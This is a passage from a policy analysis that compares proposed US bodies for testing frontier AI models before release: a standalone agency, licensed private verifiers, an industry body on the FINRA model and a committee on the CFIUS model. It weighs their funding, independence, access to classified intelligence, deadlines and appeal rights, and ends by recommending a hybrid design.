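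Many people in AI safety consider CAISI too political to regulate anyone, because the Commerce Secretary can fire its director at will. Rasser agrees, and sees this as a reason to write the agency's independence into law. Its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, with limits on moving between the agency and the industry. Its money would come from Congress instead of company fees. It would have to publish unclassified findings, and it would close unless Congress periodically renewed it.

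Fixed terms help only if the President can't fire the agency's leaders at will. The Supreme Court struck down that kind of protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020, so Congress could not rely on it here. The requirement to publish findings may last longer, because a President who replaced the leaders would still have to explain any restriction on a model.

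A permanent agency would also be easier for other countries to work with than a group of American departments. Rasser hopes that the United States and its allies will eventually accept each other's security evaluations, starting with the ten governments in CAISI's international testing network. Developers would then not have to repeat the same tests in each country. Allies that lost access to Fable 5 without warning may want to see how the agency behaves before they accept its evaluations.

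### Who should pay the testers?

Sexton considers both CAISI and private verifiers plausible reviewers. CAISI could get classified information more easily, and its role would be clear. But government agencies can be slow, and letting one decide on releases makes it easier for the White House to interfere. Verifiers might work faster and be harder for politicians to control, but the labs would pay them, and they could end up approving models without real scrutiny.

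The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* gives a better reason to use private testers: adequate tests don't exist yet. Several competing organizations may find good methods sooner than one office would. But competition could also lower standards, since a developer that can choose its verifier may prefer an easy one. The outcome depends largely on how strictly the government enforces its licenses.

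Licensing would bring back some of the politics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. The July bill would require IVOs to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding. An Under Secretary who disliked effective altruists might find reasons to refuse them a license, and one close to the industry might license evaluators friendly to it.

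Private auditing is starting before Congress has passed any of these proposals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. No law yet gives the auditors a license that could be revoked. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for compulsory audits and government-set standards.

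### An industry body modeled on Wall Street's

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The White House was soon reviewing a similar idea that Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

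AI developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective.

In the Council's article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy find the idea reasonable but worry about how it would be funded. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings were far too generous. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public members a majority on its board, but public representatives can also develop conflicts of interest.

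The comparison with finance also fails on secrecy. No FINRA inspection has ever produced a finding that was itself a national security asset, but a body that tests frontier models soon would. Its early access to every leading lab's models would also make it a prime target for foreign spies. The public might stop seeing it as independent if the intelligence agencies took too much control to protect it, but without their involvement it might fail to examine dangers that only they knew about. CFIUS has a well-tested solution, since its members can all see classified evidence and the law protects what companies file.

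The article's main recommendation is that money from outside the industry should pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while companies pay for shared testing tools. This seems right whatever body does the testing, because a developer that helps pay for a computer cluster has much less influence over the result than one that helps set the passing mark.

### What the companies want

OpenAI's plan would require models to pass an assessment before release, with CAISI in charge and private assessors doing much of the work. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, thinks the plan's effectiveness would be limited by CAISI's staff and tools. It also notes that the private assessors would have to start almost from scratch. Since there are only about five frontier labs to cover, government testers might be quicker and more independent.

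OpenAI proposes leaving developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor. This is a surprising offer from a company that might have to pay, and liability could give developers a reason to meet the other duties. But OpenAI has stated it only as a principle, and nobody can tell how much it would cost until someone writes the legal standard.

Anthropic also wants mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Both companies have suffered from improvised decisions, so they have a sincere interest in a predictable process. They also have a commercial interest, because large developers can afford assessors and lawyers more easily than their smaller rivals can, and companies usually have more influence over private assessors and industry bodies than over the NSA.

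These interests are a reason to check the plans' details, particularly who chooses the assessor and who can overrule it, but the plans may still be good. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which says AI companies cannot be trusted to set the rules, also wants compulsory outside evaluation.

### The committee against its rivals

The table compares a committee that copied CFIUS with the three main alternatives.

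| | CFIUS-style committee | Rasser's agency | Licensed verifiers (July FRONTIER Act) | Industry body (Hassabis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developer's filing | Planned release, or a credible report of an acute threat | Assessments of the largest developers | Planned release |
| Decider | Departments together, or the President | The agency | Secretary of Commerce | The body, under a government supervisor |
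| Power to block | President only | Temporary orders | Emergency order to suspend or restrict | Later, once taking part is compulsory |
| Deadline | 90 days, with possible extensions | 30 days, or 72 hours in an emergency | 72 hours for a verifier to report an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 30 days |
| Appeal | Courts cannot review the President's findings | Courts | Courts, unless the law limits review | The supervisor, then courts, if it copies FINRA |
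| Security agencies | Assess the threat and vote | Lend staff and join in acute cases | Can't easily share secrets with private testers | Undecided |

A single agency would offer developers the best terms on timing and appeals. It would also be clearly responsible for its decisions, since it could not blame other departments. Its staff would see every version of every leading model and learn how each developer works, while the people who vote on a committee usually have other jobs.

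But an agency with one job may do it too cautiously. The public will blame it for a disaster it failed to prevent, and will rarely notice the medical research or software repairs that its delays held up. The agency can also become too lenient if its staff come to depend on the developers for access and future jobs.

A committee is more likely to consider the different effects of a decision. The June order cut off customers in allied countries, which was a diplomatic problem as well as a technical one. A State Department official with a vote might have asked for an exemption for close allies, and a Treasury official might have asked how the shutdown would affect banks that used the models. Testers can't be expected to know about these diplomatic and financial effects.

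An agency with enough staff who hold security clearances could match most of the committee's advantage in working with classified information. Private verifiers and an industry body would find that harder, which is the best argument against leaving the whole job to them.

### One flaw, three designs

Suppose a developer has been selling hosted access to a model for a month when researchers at a rival company report that they bypassed its safeguards and got it to write code to exploit one software flaw.

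Suppose the law lets the committee reopen a clearance on new evidence, which CFIUS cannot do. The chair circulates the report, and each department asks its own experts. Commerce might think the flaw is minor while Defense wants the model withdrawn. The departments might compromise within days. In June, officials and Anthropic reached a compromise within weeks. If the departments don't agree, the case could take the full 90 days and go to the President.

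**The single agency.** By Thursday, Rasser's agency has repeated the attack and compared the results with its earlier tests. It finds that several older models can write the same code. It orders a fix and some monitoring, and customers keep access to the model. Within 30 days, the agency issues a written finding, which the developer can challenge in court.

The licensed verifier, or IVO, already knows the developer's systems, so it may understand the flaw first. Code for a single flaw probably doesn't threaten 50 lives or $1 billion of property, so the IVO has no duty to alert the Secretary of Commerce. The flaw isn't a "critical safety incident" under the July text either, since nobody has stolen the weights or lost control of the model. The IVO recommends a fix, the developer makes it, and the government may not learn of the flaw for months.

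So far the agency and the verifier do better than the committee. But suppose that on Tuesday the NSA learns from a secret source that a foreign intelligence service is using the same technique against hospitals. The committee's members hear at once and now have a reason to agree on temporary restrictions. The agency probably hears too, through staff borrowed from the NSA, and escalates the case. The verifier hasn't heard, so it still believes that the problem is small and its client is satisfied.

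### A committee for hard cases only

Rasser's ladder already contains a mixed design, because other departments become involved only at the top. Congress could develop this into a general rule, under which a civilian agency tests every covered model, handles ordinary flaws and clears most releases by itself. A committee would decide only when:

- a developer wanted to publish the weights of a model that had passed a danger threshold
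- the agency proposed to take a model away from its existing customers
- secret intelligence contradicted the agency's test results

Private verifiers could still do some of the testing in this system, as long as the agency could repeat their work and see the evidence behind it. Sexton wants the intelligence agencies to be consulted in every evaluation. Consultation need not mean a vote every time, because an intelligence agency that sees no problem can tell the testers so.

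The committee would need a short deadline and a default. For example, if its members had not agreed after ten days, the civilian agency's recommendation would take effect. A deadlock would then delay a decision by days instead of months, and a department that wanted a different result would have to persuade the others before the deadline.

The difficult part is deciding who can refer a case to the committee as hard. If only the agency's director can, he may withhold embarrassing cases, but if any department can, the committee may end up reviewing everything. Export licensing rules discourage trivial appeals by requiring a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, to sign each one and give the legal grounds. Departments would probably choose AI cases more carefully if they had to meet the same requirement.
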